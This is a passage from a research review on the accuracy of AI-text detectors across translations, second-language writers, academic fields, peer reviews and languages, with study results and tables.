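The disagreement is partly about what a detector is for. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like, identifying the process that produced it, and certifying that a particular person wrote it. A translated paper can have machine-like wording and still be entirely its author's work. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), which describes a tool for checking news and other online content, treats machine translation and grammar correction as legitimate and says detection should focus on text meant to mislead. But wording alone is weak evidence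 of intent, and a classifier that has not been trained to recognise translations has no obvious way to exclude them.

Some later datasets have followed Rosati in giving translation its own label, though the competition's successor did not. *Papilusion at DAGPap24* (2024) lists the successor's four labels as human text, text with synonyms swapped in, text from ChatGPT, and summaries. In *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further than Rosati by training a detector, HERO, to sort English articles into eight categories, four of them for text translated from Chinese, Russian, Spanish or French. They note that ordinary detectors, including Binoculars, often flag translations.

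HERO's results suggest that finer labels don't solve domain shift. Wang and colleagues trained it on New York Times articles and Llama-3's versions of them. They measured how well it ranked the texts in each category above the rest, with 100 being perfect and about 12.5 expected from random ranking. HERO scored 98.3 on similar articles, but its score fell to 60.1 on student essays with the same generator, and to between 41.9 and 76.9 on New York Times articles with four unfamiliar generators. The translations were again made by translating English text into another language and back, which Wang and colleagues say may make them easier to detect than real translations.

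### Detectors and machine translation since 2025

*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to the SciELO test. They avoided the problem of labels by asking only whether a person or a machine had translated a text. For English, they fine-tuned two multilingual models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on European Union legal texts translated by professionals and by four open-weight machine translators. They then tested the detectors on more legal text and on medical text from the World Health Organization. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of human and machine translations classified correctly. Guessing gives .50.

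| Detector | Legal, single sentences | Medical, single sentences | Legal, up to 300 tokens | Medical, up to 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | .66 | .52 | .80 | .74 |
| XLM-R | .71 | .51 | .66 | .86 |

On single sentences, moving from law to medicine reduced both detectors to chance, much as in Rosati's test. Their errors were also similar. They caught about 69% of the machine translations of medical sentences, but their balanced accuracy was near .5, so they also wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the human translations. On longer passages, mDeBERTa lost only .06 in the new field, and XLM-R did better on medicine than on law. The shift to medical text was therefore most damaging on short text, which makes the unknown length of Rosati's passages more important.

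Accuracy also fell when the detector had not been trained on a translator's output. On single medical sentences, mDeBERTa detected 73% of translations by the four programs in its training data and 63% of those by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Yemanberhan and colleagues asked these three models whether a medical sentence was a machine translation, the models correctly labelled only 15% to 17% of machine translations, and they labelled most human translations as human. As with SciELO, the "human" texts may include some corrected machine translations.

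None of this shows how a commercial detector classifies a human-written paper that a machine has translated, and there is little evidence on that question. *Translating with AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors*, by Translate a Book, reports that Pangram classed 495 of 500 samples from 100 translated books as human. Translate a Book sells AI translation, so it has an interest in the result. Pangram also classed text from Google Translate as fully human, but the company acknowledges that it tested few translation models.

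*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* reports a contrary result. Pangram scored a 2015 *Science* abstract, translated into French by GPT, as 50% AI. The score dropped to 32% when the researchers deleted four subheadings and changed nothing else. This is only one abstract, but it is a scientific one, and ChatGPT certainly did not write the original. Together, the books and the abstract suggest that Pangram often, but not reliably, labels machine translations as human-written. Nobody appears to have repeated Rosati's test with a current commercial detector and a large set of scientific papers.

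### Authors who write in a second language

Detectors may also falsely flag text that non-native speakers write directly in English. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Schnell recounts that the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, that all seven flagged the same 18, and that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average false positive rate was 5.1%.

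Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, which is lower in text by writers with a smaller English vocabulary because they choose more predictable words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which restates the work, describes a supporting experiment. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays (11.6%, according to Schnell) after ChatGPT made their word choices sound more native, and flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

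The comparison had weaknesses because the two groups differed in age, country and essay task as well as first language, and the essays were short. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later reported finding a significant gap only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the same two sets of essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. The gap is less than half what it was in 2023, but the detector is still unfit for judging non-native English writers. Perplexity no longer seems to be the cause, because Plagramme's scores on these essays were almost unrelated to it.

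Their work mainly concerned Czech, where the gap nearly disappeared. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of essays by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance. The non-native essays were also less predictable than the native ones, the reverse of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that a limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less predictable. They suggest that mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because its word endings are more complicated.

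They also found an apparent bias caused by a formatting difference. A detector they had trained wrongly flagged 47.6% of the non-native essays but only 28.4% of the native ones. The native essays contained a special space character that none of the other texts had. After the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector flagged 57.6% of the native essays, a higher rate than for the non-native ones.

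Differences like these can confound any comparison between groups of writers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) instead compared documents with their edited versions. It used 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, each before and after a native speaker edited it for the company Wordvice. About half were academic papers, and many of the rest were application essays. If non-native English triggers false flags, editing should reduce them.

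Editing reduced false positives for only some detectors. On documents from before 2023, it cut the share wrongly flagged by MAGE, a supervised detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the share for Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on predictability, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Al Ali and colleagues' explanation would fit this rise, because editors remove mistakes and so make the text more predictable. ChatGPT's changes to the TOEFL essays instead enriched the vocabulary, which made the text less predictable.

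The overall error rates are less informative than these changes. They range from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on word ranks, but Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores and applied the same cut-off of 0.5, which may suit some detectors very badly. They also had no documents by native speakers, so they couldn't test whether non-native authors are flagged more often. One of the three authors works for Wordvice.

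For published research, the best current detectors may wrongly flag different groups of authors at similar rates. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the human-written PNAS abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, so a large difference between groups is unlikely. But these abstracts had passed peer review and editing at a leading journal, and first submissions may read quite differently.

Second-language authors who use AI tools to polish their English may be at more risk of having their writing flagged as AI-generated. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, summarise their group's study of letters in a dermatology journal by authors from three Asian countries and from the United States. After an AI model had edited the letters for readability, detectors marked 75% to 85% of them as AI-generated, whatever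 the authors' language background. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that the detectors had classed 97% to 100% of the letters as human before the editing. They also object that an American affiliation is a poor sign of native English, since many researchers in the United States grew up elsewhere. This objection weakens the comparison between the groups, but not the evidence that polishing affects detection. Even a detector that treats everyone's polished text alike will flag second-language authors more often if they use such tools more often.

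First language and academic field can also interact. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on abstracts and found that their errors disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines. The range of disciplines was narrow. A reviewer of the first version pointed out in PeerJ's *Review History* for the article that its "STEM" abstracts came only from computer science journals and IEEE Access, an engineering journal, and that almost all the others came from sociology.

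## Between STEM, the humanities and the social sciences: the MGT-Academic tests

A detector might lose more accuracy between fields that have less in common than physics and biomedicine, which are both natural sciences. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* with MGT-Academic, a dataset of about 749,000 texts from STEM, the humanities and the social sciences. They trained detectors on one of these groups and ran them on the other two. In most of the tests, their best supervised detector lost almost no accuracy, far less than the GPT-2 experiment would suggest.

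### Polished papers, books and encyclopedia articles

The STEM group covers eight subjects, including physics, biology and computer science. The humanities group covers literature, law, art, history and philosophy, and the social science group covers education, economics and management. All three groups contain Wikipedia articles. The other STEM texts are arXiv preprints, and the other humanities texts are Project Gutenberg books, most of them old enough to be out of copyright. The social science group also contains economics papers from arXiv and education books from Project Gutenberg.

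Five generators rewrote the human texts: Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Moonshot, the model behind the Kimi chatbot. Liu and colleagues told each one to act as an expert editor and make the text fluent and elegant, so every machine text is a polished version of a human one. They varied the instructions a little by source, asking the generator to emphasise the author's contributions in papers and to avoid jargon in books.

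### Telling human from machine in another group

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller language model, on up to 10,000 texts from one group, half written by humans and half by a single generator. They then tested each detector on 2,000 texts, half of them written by the same generator. The table gives the F1 for two of the five generators.

| Tested on | Trained on | RoBERTa, Llama text | RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 text | DistilBERT, Llama text | DistilBERT, GPT-3.5 text |
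|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Humanities | .995 | .986 | .978 | .977 |
| Humanities | STEM | .992 | .975 | .840 | .942 |
| Humanities | Social sciences | .993 | .980 | .938 | .964 |
| STEM | STEM | .987 | .986 | .987 | .985 |
| STEM | Humanities | .984 | .907 | .876 | .810 |
| STEM | Social sciences | .985 | .988 | .940 | .943 |
| Social sciences | Social sciences | .995 | .983 | .957 | .960 |
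| Social sciences | Humanities | .995 | .959 | .930 | .918 |
| Social sciences | STEM | .995 | .973 | .967 | .946 |

RoBERTa scored at least .984 in every new group on text by the four generators other than GPT-3.5. Its lowest score was .907, on GPT-3.5's STEM text after training on the humanities. When trained on STEM, it scored .986 on the same text.

How much that drop matters to a publisher depends on which mistakes the detector made. With an F1 of .907 on a balanced test, it could have missed 17% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged no human texts, or caught every machine text and wrongly flagged about 20% of the human ones. Liu and colleagues report only F1, which is consistent with either case or anything in between.

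DistilBERT's scores fell more than RoBERTa's. Averaged over the five generators, DistilBERT scored .984 on STEM after training on STEM and .872 after training on the humanities. Each score comes from one training run. The paper also gives two sets of results for detectors tested on the group they were trained on, and these differ by up to .014 even though the set-ups appear to be the same. The small differences in RoBERTa's scores therefore mean little, but DistilBERT's losses are far too large to dismiss for this reason.

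Training on the social sciences worked well for all three groups. DistilBERT trained this way averaged .964 on the humanities and .959 on STEM, only about .02 below detectors trained in those groups. One explanation is that the social sciences lie between the other two in subject matter. Another is that the social science texts include both papers and books, while the humanities texts include no scientific papers and the STEM texts include no books. DistilBERT's large losses may come as much from the change of genre as from the change of field.

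Length may explain DistilBERT's .840 on Llama's humanities text. According to the dataset's totals, Llama's polished texts average about 270 tokens in STEM and 530 in the humanities, while human STEM texts average about 780. A detector that learned from STEM texts to associate shortness with machine writing would tend to classify Llama's longer humanities texts as human.

### Borrowed thresholds

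For zero-shot detectors, a change of group affects only the threshold. Liu and colleagues set each threshold to give the best F1 on 1,000 texts from one group, then applied it to the other groups. These are the F1 scores for Binoculars.

| Threshold set on | Llama: humanities | Llama: STEM | Llama: social sciences | GPT-3.5: humanities | GPT-3.5: STEM | GPT-3.5: social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
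| Humanities | .897 | .879 | .887 | .803 | .663 | .792 |
| STEM | .899 | .881 | .903 | .694 | .680 | .658 |
| Social sciences | .877 | .883 | .911 | .801 | .670 | .792 |

On Llama's text, the group used to set the threshold hardly mattered. On GPT-3.5's text, the STEM threshold lowered F1 by .109 in the humanities and .134 in the social sciences. But Binoculars scored only .680 with that threshold in STEM, barely above the .667 that a detector gets by flagging every text. The threshold with the best F1 there seems to flag nearly everything. When Liu and colleagues applied this threshold to Moonshot's STEM text, Binoculars scored .669, compared with .923 for a threshold set on Moonshot's own text.

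Setting thresholds by F1 therefore contributes a lot to the loss. A limit on false positives would have ruled out the STEM threshold, but Binoculars would then have missed much of GPT-3.5's text.

Liu and colleagues conclude that zero-shot detectors transfer poorly because the right threshold varies greatly between fields. Their results for raw likelihood, the simplest of these detectors, fit this conclusion. Its F1 on Llama's humanities text was .682 with a threshold from STEM and .794 with one from the humanities. The results for Fast-DetectGPT fit much less well. In 29 of 30 comparisons, using a threshold from another group lowered its F1 by no more than about .02. Its main weakness was low accuracy in every group, with an F1 between .68 and .90 even when the threshold came from the group it was tested on.

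### Naming the generator

Detectors' scores fell much more when the task was to identify which generator had produced a text. There were six labels, one for human text and one for each generator, so guessing would give an F1 of about .17. The table shows RoBERTa's scores.

| Trained on | Tested on humanities | Tested on STEM | Tested on social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | .815 | .674 | .762 |
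| STEM | .727 | .883 | .814 |
| Social sciences | .727 | .827 | .818 |

A RoBERTa detector trained on the humanities scored .674 on STEM texts, compared with .883 for one trained on STEM. The gap was larger for DistilBERT, which scored .592 when trained on the humanities and .844 when trained on STEM. The published version of the study by Liu and colleagues adds DeBERTa, which scored .689 and .868 in the same comparison. Zero-shot detectors were close to guessing even when the subject group stayed the same, mainly because most of them reduce a text to one number, which is too little to separate six sources.

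All five generators received the same instructions, so their texts probably differ less from one another than from human writing. A detector can confuse Llama with Mixtral in a new field and still correctly label the text as machine-written. The scores for naming generators therefore understate how well detectors would work for a journal that only wants to know whether a machine wrote a manuscript. They are more relevant to someone tracing a batch of fake papers to one source.

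Adding a few labelled texts from the social sciences raised the supervised detectors' F1 for identifying which model generated a text in that field by 3.7% on average. Liu and colleagues also report a gain of 13.2% for distinguishing human from machine text, but that was for detectors tested on an unfamiliar generator, Llama, rather than on a new field. Labelled texts from a new field could do little to improve RoBERTa's F1, which was usually above .98 without them.

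### Easy and hard subjects within arXiv

Broad groups such as STEM can hide differences between their subjects. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) report results separately for 20 arXiv subjects, using only abstracts. The human-written abstracts date from before ChatGPT's release. To produce the machine-generated ones, they gave 11 generators the title of a real paper and an abstract from the same subject to imitate.

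The tests scored nine existing detectors only at thresholds where they catch at least half of the machine texts and wrongly flag at most 5% of the human ones. The score runs from 0, when no threshold achieves this, to 100. Number theory was the hardest subject, with an average of 32.2, followed by combinatorics (35.6) and algebraic geometry (36.4). The easiest was the astrophysics of galaxies, at 61.2. Computer vision scored 59.0, so the results don't divide neatly between mathematical and descriptive subjects.

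Thorat and Caines suggest that human-written mathematics abstracts often contain LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, and that this confuses detectors. They also trained their own detectors on abstracts from all 20 subjects. On a stricter score, which requires a detector to catch at least 80% of the machine texts, the best of these reached 90.7 on number theory and 99.9 on galaxies. Number theory again scored lower than galaxies, even though the detectors had now trained on both.

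Number theory thus seems harder for detectors, whether or not they have trained on it, so a low score there may not come from domain shift. The exact ranking is less certain because each subject has only about 500 human test abstracts, so the 5% limit depends on the 25 or so that look most machine-written.

Training a detector on many kinds of text at once can work. In the competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), all the test texts came from domains in the training data, and several entries caught more than 99% of the machine text at a false positive rate of 5%.

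### Why the losses were smaller than with GPT-2

Without labelled target texts, Rodriguez and colleagues' detectors reached an accuracy of at most .67, even when trained on text from roughly the right field. RoBERTa did far better in MGT-Academic, and more training data cannot be the reason. Liu and colleagues trained on at most 10,000 texts in three passes, while Rodriguez and colleagues used up to 100,000 abstracts and eight passes. The shorter training may have helped, since long training on poorly matched text seemed to hurt accuracy in the GPT-2 experiment.

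A more likely reason is that, unlike in the GPT-2 experiment, each detector was trained and tested on text from the same generator. Because the same model polished the texts in every group, any stylistic patterns it repeated across fields would have helped the detector.

Liu and colleagues' tests with a changed generator support this, at least for GPT-3.5. A RoBERTa trained on GPT-3.5's STEM text had an F1 of .986 on similar text but .666 on STEM text by GPT-4o mini, a drop four times as large as RoBERTa's worst from a change of group. Most of the errors must have been missed machine texts, about half of all the machine texts, because the human texts were of the same kind as in training. However, RoBERTa's average F1 stayed above .98 when it was trained on one of the other four generators and tested on another, so a new generator is not always a problem.

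The study can't show how much the shared instructions helped, because all the machine texts were made by polishing. Xia, Stańczak and Roth note in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* that detectors often struggle with text from prompts that were not used in training. An author who asks for a whole section from a few notes might get text quite unlike a polished draft.

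DACTYL shows how badly a detector can do when the generators, the prompts and the source of the human text all change. Thorat and Caines trained their detectors on abstracts and five other kinds of writing, including Amazon reviews and news. They then tested them on AuTexTification, an older dataset of Amazon reviews and news in which the machine texts continue the opening of a human text. The detector that did best on DACTYL's own test texts scored 98.6 out of 100 on those texts and 0.9 on AuTexTification, even though it had been trained on both reviews and news. These figures use a version of their score that allows up to 30% false positives.

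Detectors can make serious errors simply because human text comes from a new source. One of the DACTYL detectors, based on the language model ModernBERT, wrongly flagged 0.09% of the human student essays in DACTYL. At the same threshold, it flagged 91.4% of the human essays in a collection that includes work by South Korean university students learning English. A second detector used a larger model, DeBERTa, and a training method that directly rewards high recall at low false positive rates. Its false positive rate rose only from 1.8% to 5.9%. The training method seems to have helped, because DeBERTa did worse on these essays with ordinary training, but the same method made one of the smaller models worse.

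MGT-Academic avoids part of this problem by including Wikipedia in every group. A detector trained on Wikipedia articles about history can be tested on chemistry articles with a similar layout and tone. The average scores are good, but Liu and colleagues do not give separate scores for Wikipedia, papers and books, so the loss on papers could be larger than average. Their dataset would allow a cleaner test because the chemistry, medicine and management data contain only Wikipedia text. Training on chemistry and testing on management would change the subject and keep the genre.

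Differences in length may also have helped. Human texts average about 780 tokens in STEM and 840 in the humanities, while GPT-3.5's average about 240 and 205. RoBERTa processes at most 512 tokens, so a typical human paper or book passage fills its input and a typical GPT-3.5 text fills less than half. A detector could learn this difference in one group and use it in another. Length can't be the only signal, because the detectors also did fairly well on texts of about 100 words, where human and machine texts must have been about equally long. But Liu and colleagues tested these short texts only within groups, so the results don't show how RoBERTa would transfer if the lengths matched.

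The way Liu and colleagues cleaned the STEM texts probably had the opposite effect. They kept human papers with up to 500 dollar signs, which mark formulas in LaTeX, but dropped machine texts with more than 50, so any text with more than 50 was human. A detector trained on STEM could learn this rule, while one trained on old books and Wikipedia had little chance to. Some of the gap between .986 and .907 may come from this rule rather than from differences in how scientists and humanists write.

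## From papers to peer reviews, and from English to other languages

Training and testing on the same generator's text probably helped Liu and colleagues' detectors, but it doesn't always keep a detector accurate. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) also kept the generator the same, but they changed both the genre and the subject of the text, and some of their detectors did worse than guessing. They then tested how well a detector trained in one language works in others.

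M4 is a collection of about 148,000 human and machine texts in seven languages. Most of the experiments used early-2023 ChatGPT and davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same period. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are too, but they still show the different ways a detector can fail.

### One generator, five kinds of text

The English texts are Wikipedia articles, WikiHow instructions, answers from Reddit, arXiv abstracts, and peer reviews of papers on machine learning and language processing. The generators wrote articles and abstracts from a title, and reviews from a paper's title and sometimes its abstract. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one kind of text at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives its accuracy on ChatGPT's text, in percent.

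| Trained on | Wikipedia | WikiHow | Reddit | arXiv abstracts | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 99.7 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| WikiHow | 18.3 | 99.7 | 89.3 | 96.9 | 84.4 |
| Reddit | 79.1 | 82.4 | 89.7 | 99.5 | 80.6 |
| arXiv abstracts | 91.5 | 75.7 | 95.9 | 100 | 52.4 |
| Peer reviews | 58.2 | 66.0 | 75.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |

The detector trained on arXiv abstracts made no mistakes on other abstracts and scored 91.5% on Wikipedia, but its accuracy on peer reviews was only 52.4%. The detector trained on reviews lost almost no accuracy on abstracts, where it scored 99.0%. The direction of transfer also mattered between abstracts and Wikipedia, since the detector trained on Wikipedia scored only 55.6% on abstracts.

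Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes a detector made. The false positive rates below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report.

| Trained on | Tested on | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Wikipedia | 99.6% | about 17% |
| arXiv abstracts | Peer reviews | 100% | about 63% |
| Wikipedia | arXiv abstracts | 11.4% | about 0.2% |
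| Wikipedia | Peer reviews | 0% | about 20% |
| Peer reviews | arXiv abstracts | 98.0% | 0% |
| WikiHow | Wikipedia | 7.8% | about 71% |

The arXiv detector caught every machine-written review, but it also flagged most of the human ones. Its precision was 33.8%, so people had written about two-thirds of the reviews it flagged. We can infer from the scores that the test had roughly three human reviews for each machine-written one, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 76% accurate.

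The Wikipedia detector failed on abstracts in the opposite way. It missed 88.6% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged almost none of the others. This kind of failure is harder to notice, because a journal whose detector flags almost nothing could easily conclude that its authors don't use AI, whereas a conference that flagged most of its reviewers would soon get complaints.

When tested on Wikipedia, the WikiHow detector flagged far more human articles than machine ones as machine-generated. Its accuracy was 18.3%, so reversing every verdict would have raised it to 81.7%. The detector had evidently learned a real difference between human and machine instructions that is reversed in encyclopedia articles.

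Wang and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's losses to overfitting. When they examined which features drove individual verdicts, they found that detectors relied on the distribution of words. That might explain the false alarms on reviews, because ChatGPT's abstracts and human reviews both tend to describe a paper from the outside, with phrases such as "this paper proposes". This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the other failures.

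### The same texts with another model or generator

ELECTRA, a language model originally trained to spot words that another model had substituted, did far better than RoBERTa after fine-tuning on the same texts. When fine-tuned on arXiv abstracts, it scored 98.7% on peer reviews, compared with RoBERTa's 52.4%. When fine-tuned on Wikipedia, it scored 97.8% on abstracts, compared with RoBERTa's 55.6%. ChatGPT's writing therefore had features that carried over between genres, but RoBERTa had relied on other features.

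ELECTRA's advantage depended on the generator. With davinci-003's text, its accuracy on reviews after training on abstracts was 58.3%. RoBERTa's was 26.3%, because it flagged about 97% of the human reviews as machine-written. Transfer from reviews to abstracts had been easy with ChatGPT's text, but with davinci-003's, RoBERTa's accuracy was 53.3%, and it missed more than 93% of the machine-written abstracts. So the asymmetry between reviews and abstracts also depends on the generator.

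The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' ranking of training sources. They conclude that training on Reddit usually transfers best and training on academic text worst, because academic style is so specific. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, likewise found that training on questions and answers often transferred better than training on film reviews. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT's text, Wikipedia was the worst training source for RoBERTa and the best for ELECTRA.

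Wang and colleagues also tested GPTZero, a commercial detector that had not been trained on M4. It caught 87.2% of ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles, 70.8% of its peer reviews and 26.2% of its abstracts. For this early version of GPTZero, at least, the detection rate on one kind of academic writing was a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Peer reviews in later tests

Including reviews in the training data seems to remove much of the problem. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose English training data included peer reviews like those in M4. The test included new reviews written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The organisers' RoBERTa detector classified 92.2% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 74.9% of all the English test texts. The 14 teams that beat it overall scored between 92.1% and 97.4% on reviews.

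A familiar genre did not always help this much. The training data also included student essays, but the organisers' detector scored only 63.4% on essays written for IELTS, an English test. The organisers point out that native speakers wrote the training essays and that the IELTS candidates were learners.

Detectors without such training do worse on reviews, especially when few false positives are acceptable. Yu, Luo and colleagues (*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, 2025) collected 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another leading AI conference. People wrote half of the reviews, and language models wrote the other half using the full paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines. In the main tests, all the human reviews predated ChatGPT. The researchers set each threshold on ICLR reviews and applied it to reviews from both conferences.

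Binoculars was the best of the 18 existing detectors they tried. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of human reviews, it caught 85.5% of Gemini's reviews, 77.0% of Claude's and 45.2% of GPT-4o's. At 0.1%, it caught only 17.1% of GPT-4o's. Hans and colleagues had reported that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news, stories and essays at an even stricter limit, but both the generators and the genre were different. The thresholds carried over well between the conferences, with Binoculars flagging 1.0% of the human test reviews at the 1% setting and 0.2% at the 0.1% setting.

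A detector of machine-generated reviews can use the paper under review, whereas most other texts come with no such source. Yu and colleagues' own method asks a language model to review the same paper, converts both reviews into embeddings, and flags the submitted review if the two are too similar. It caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews at the 0.1% setting. The method flagged only 5.8% of reviews that GPT-4.1 had expanded from bullet points taken from human reviews, so it would miss many reviews in which a person supplied the ideas.

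Many conferences would want a detector not to flag human reviews that a language model has only polished, but commercial detectors don't reliably meet that requirement. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram classed 3.1% of such reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero 3.4%. Neither figure counts reviews that the detectors labelled as mixed.

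### Training in one language and testing in another

Wang and colleagues used XLM-R, the multilingual version of RoBERTa, for the language tests in M4. They fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's text and human text in one language, then tested it in all seven. The English set combined all five kinds of text, and each of the other languages had its own source. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

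| Trained on | English | Chinese | Russian | Bulgarian | Indonesian | Urdu | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (all five kinds) | 98.6 | 97.5 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 57.7 | 96.5 |
| Chinese (questions and answers) | 61.8 | 99.4 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 81.8 | 62.7 |
| Russian (mixed sources) | 59.1 | 92.6 | 97.5 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 55.5 | 86.2 |
| Bulgarian (news) | 83.8 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 96.9 | 92.6 | 64.9 | 88.3 |
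| Indonesian (news) | 65.9 | 59.9 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 98.4 | 50.6 | 54.6 |
| Urdu (news) | 50.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 99.9 | 50.5 |
| Arabic (Wikipedia) | 76.4 | 87.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 96.8 |
| All seven | 98.3 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 83.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 96.7 |

Accuracy was highest when a detector trained on English was tested on Chinese (97.5%), and lowest when one trained on Urdu was tested on English or Russian (50.0%). The F1 scores show that the Urdu detector flagged practically every text in the other languages. The Indonesian detector flagged almost no Urdu texts, with an F1 of 2.3 out of 100. Both had an accuracy of about 50%.

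A shared script or language family explains little about how well a detector trained on one language works on another. Chinese and Arabic don't use the English alphabet, yet the detector trained on English worked very well on both. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, but the detector trained on Arabic scored lower on Urdu (67.7%) than the one trained on Chinese (81.8%). Bulgarian and Russian are both Slavic languages written in Cyrillic, but the detector trained on Bulgarian did worse on Russian than on Indonesian.

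The source of the text may explain some of these results better. The English training set contained Reddit answers and Wikipedia articles but no news. Training on it worked best for Chinese, represented by answers, and Arabic, represented by Wikipedia, and accuracy was much lower on all three languages represented by news. Training on Bulgarian news gave 92.6% accuracy on Indonesian news, but training on Indonesian news gave only 67.6% on Bulgarian news, so a shared source did not guarantee high accuracy either.

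The Urdu articles also differed in that ChatGPT wrote them at temperature 0, which makes it pick the likeliest word each time, while it wrote the other languages' texts at its default temperature. Some of the apparent language barrier may come from this difference.

Accuracy also depended a good deal on luck in training. The Indonesian detector averaged 65.9% on English with a standard deviation of 21.1 points, so it must have worked quite well in some runs and not at all in others.

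Training on all seven languages gave at least 95% accuracy on every language except Bulgarian, where accuracy was 83.4%. Training on Bulgarian alone gave 96.9%. With davinci-003's text, the corresponding scores were 85.2% and 99.6%. As in some of the earlier experiments, adding a lot of other text seems to have made the relevant examples less effective.

### Unseen languages in later benchmarks

The 2025 competition that Wang and colleagues organised also had a multilingual half, which tested detectors on 15 languages. Six of these (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Norwegian and Vietnamese) did not appear in the training data. The results only partly support the organisers' conclusion that accuracy declines significantly on unseen languages. The winning team averaged about 78% on the nine familiar languages and 74% on the six unseen ones, but the organisers' own XLM-R detector averaged about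 74% on the familiar languages and 81% on the unseen ones.

The third-placed team, Nota AI, built a separate detector for unseen languages. It combined the word probabilities from several language models with a multilingual model's representation of the text's meaning. It averaged about 80% on the six languages, slightly less than the organisers' ordinary detector.

These averages are a poor measure of transfer because the languages differed in much more than familiarity. Each language had its own mix of sources, and the organisers' detector scored 94.1% on questions and answers but 61.6% on news. It scored 55.3% on Russian, a familiar language. On Italian, also a familiar language, 18 of the 25 ranked teams scored exactly 52.9%, the score a detector gets by giving every text the same label. Three teams scored 0.0% on Hebrew, which is hard to explain unless almost all the Hebrew texts were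 of one class. If they were, a high score on Hebrew could simply reflect a tendency to choose that class.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared languages more cleanly in *DetectRL-X*. They collected the same six kinds of text, including academic writing, in eight languages and used the same four generators for all of them, so a detector could be tested on a new language without also changing the genre or generator. They also ran a harder version of the task with a third class, human text that a language model had polished, expanded or condensed.

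The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two supervised detectors, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts in the training data. Each score is the average F1 across classes, so a detector that labelled every text as machine-written would score about 33 with two classes and 17 with three.

| Detector and task | No change | New language | New kind of text | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
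| mDeBERTa, two classes | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.9 | 99.2 |
| XLM-R, two classes | 99.5 | 88.4 | 85.0 | 99.1 |
| mDeBERTa, three classes | 95.8 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 88.1 |
| XLM-R, three classes | 93.0 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 80.2 |

With two classes, mDeBERTa lost less than four points in a new language. This is much better than most of the M4 results, likely in part because the genres and generators matched. The variety of the training data may also have helped. A new kind of text lowered scores more than a new language did. A new generator had little effect, though all four generators were commercial chatbots of about the same age.

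With the third class included, MDeBERTa's score fell by more than 36 points in a new language, and XLM-R's by about 44. This matters for scientific writing because many authors who write in a second language use AI to polish their own text. A detector that separates fully human from fully machine text in a new language may still be unable to tell a polished paper from a generated one.

Averaged over four detectors, F1 fell by about 19 points when the detectors moved from Indo-European languages to Arabic or Chinese. Zero-shot detectors accounted for most of this drop. mDeBERTa stayed above 95 even in Arabic and Chinese, with two classes and a threshold chosen for overall performance. Training in the target language is still safer. Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, found that supervised detectors trained on Central European languages did best in those languages.

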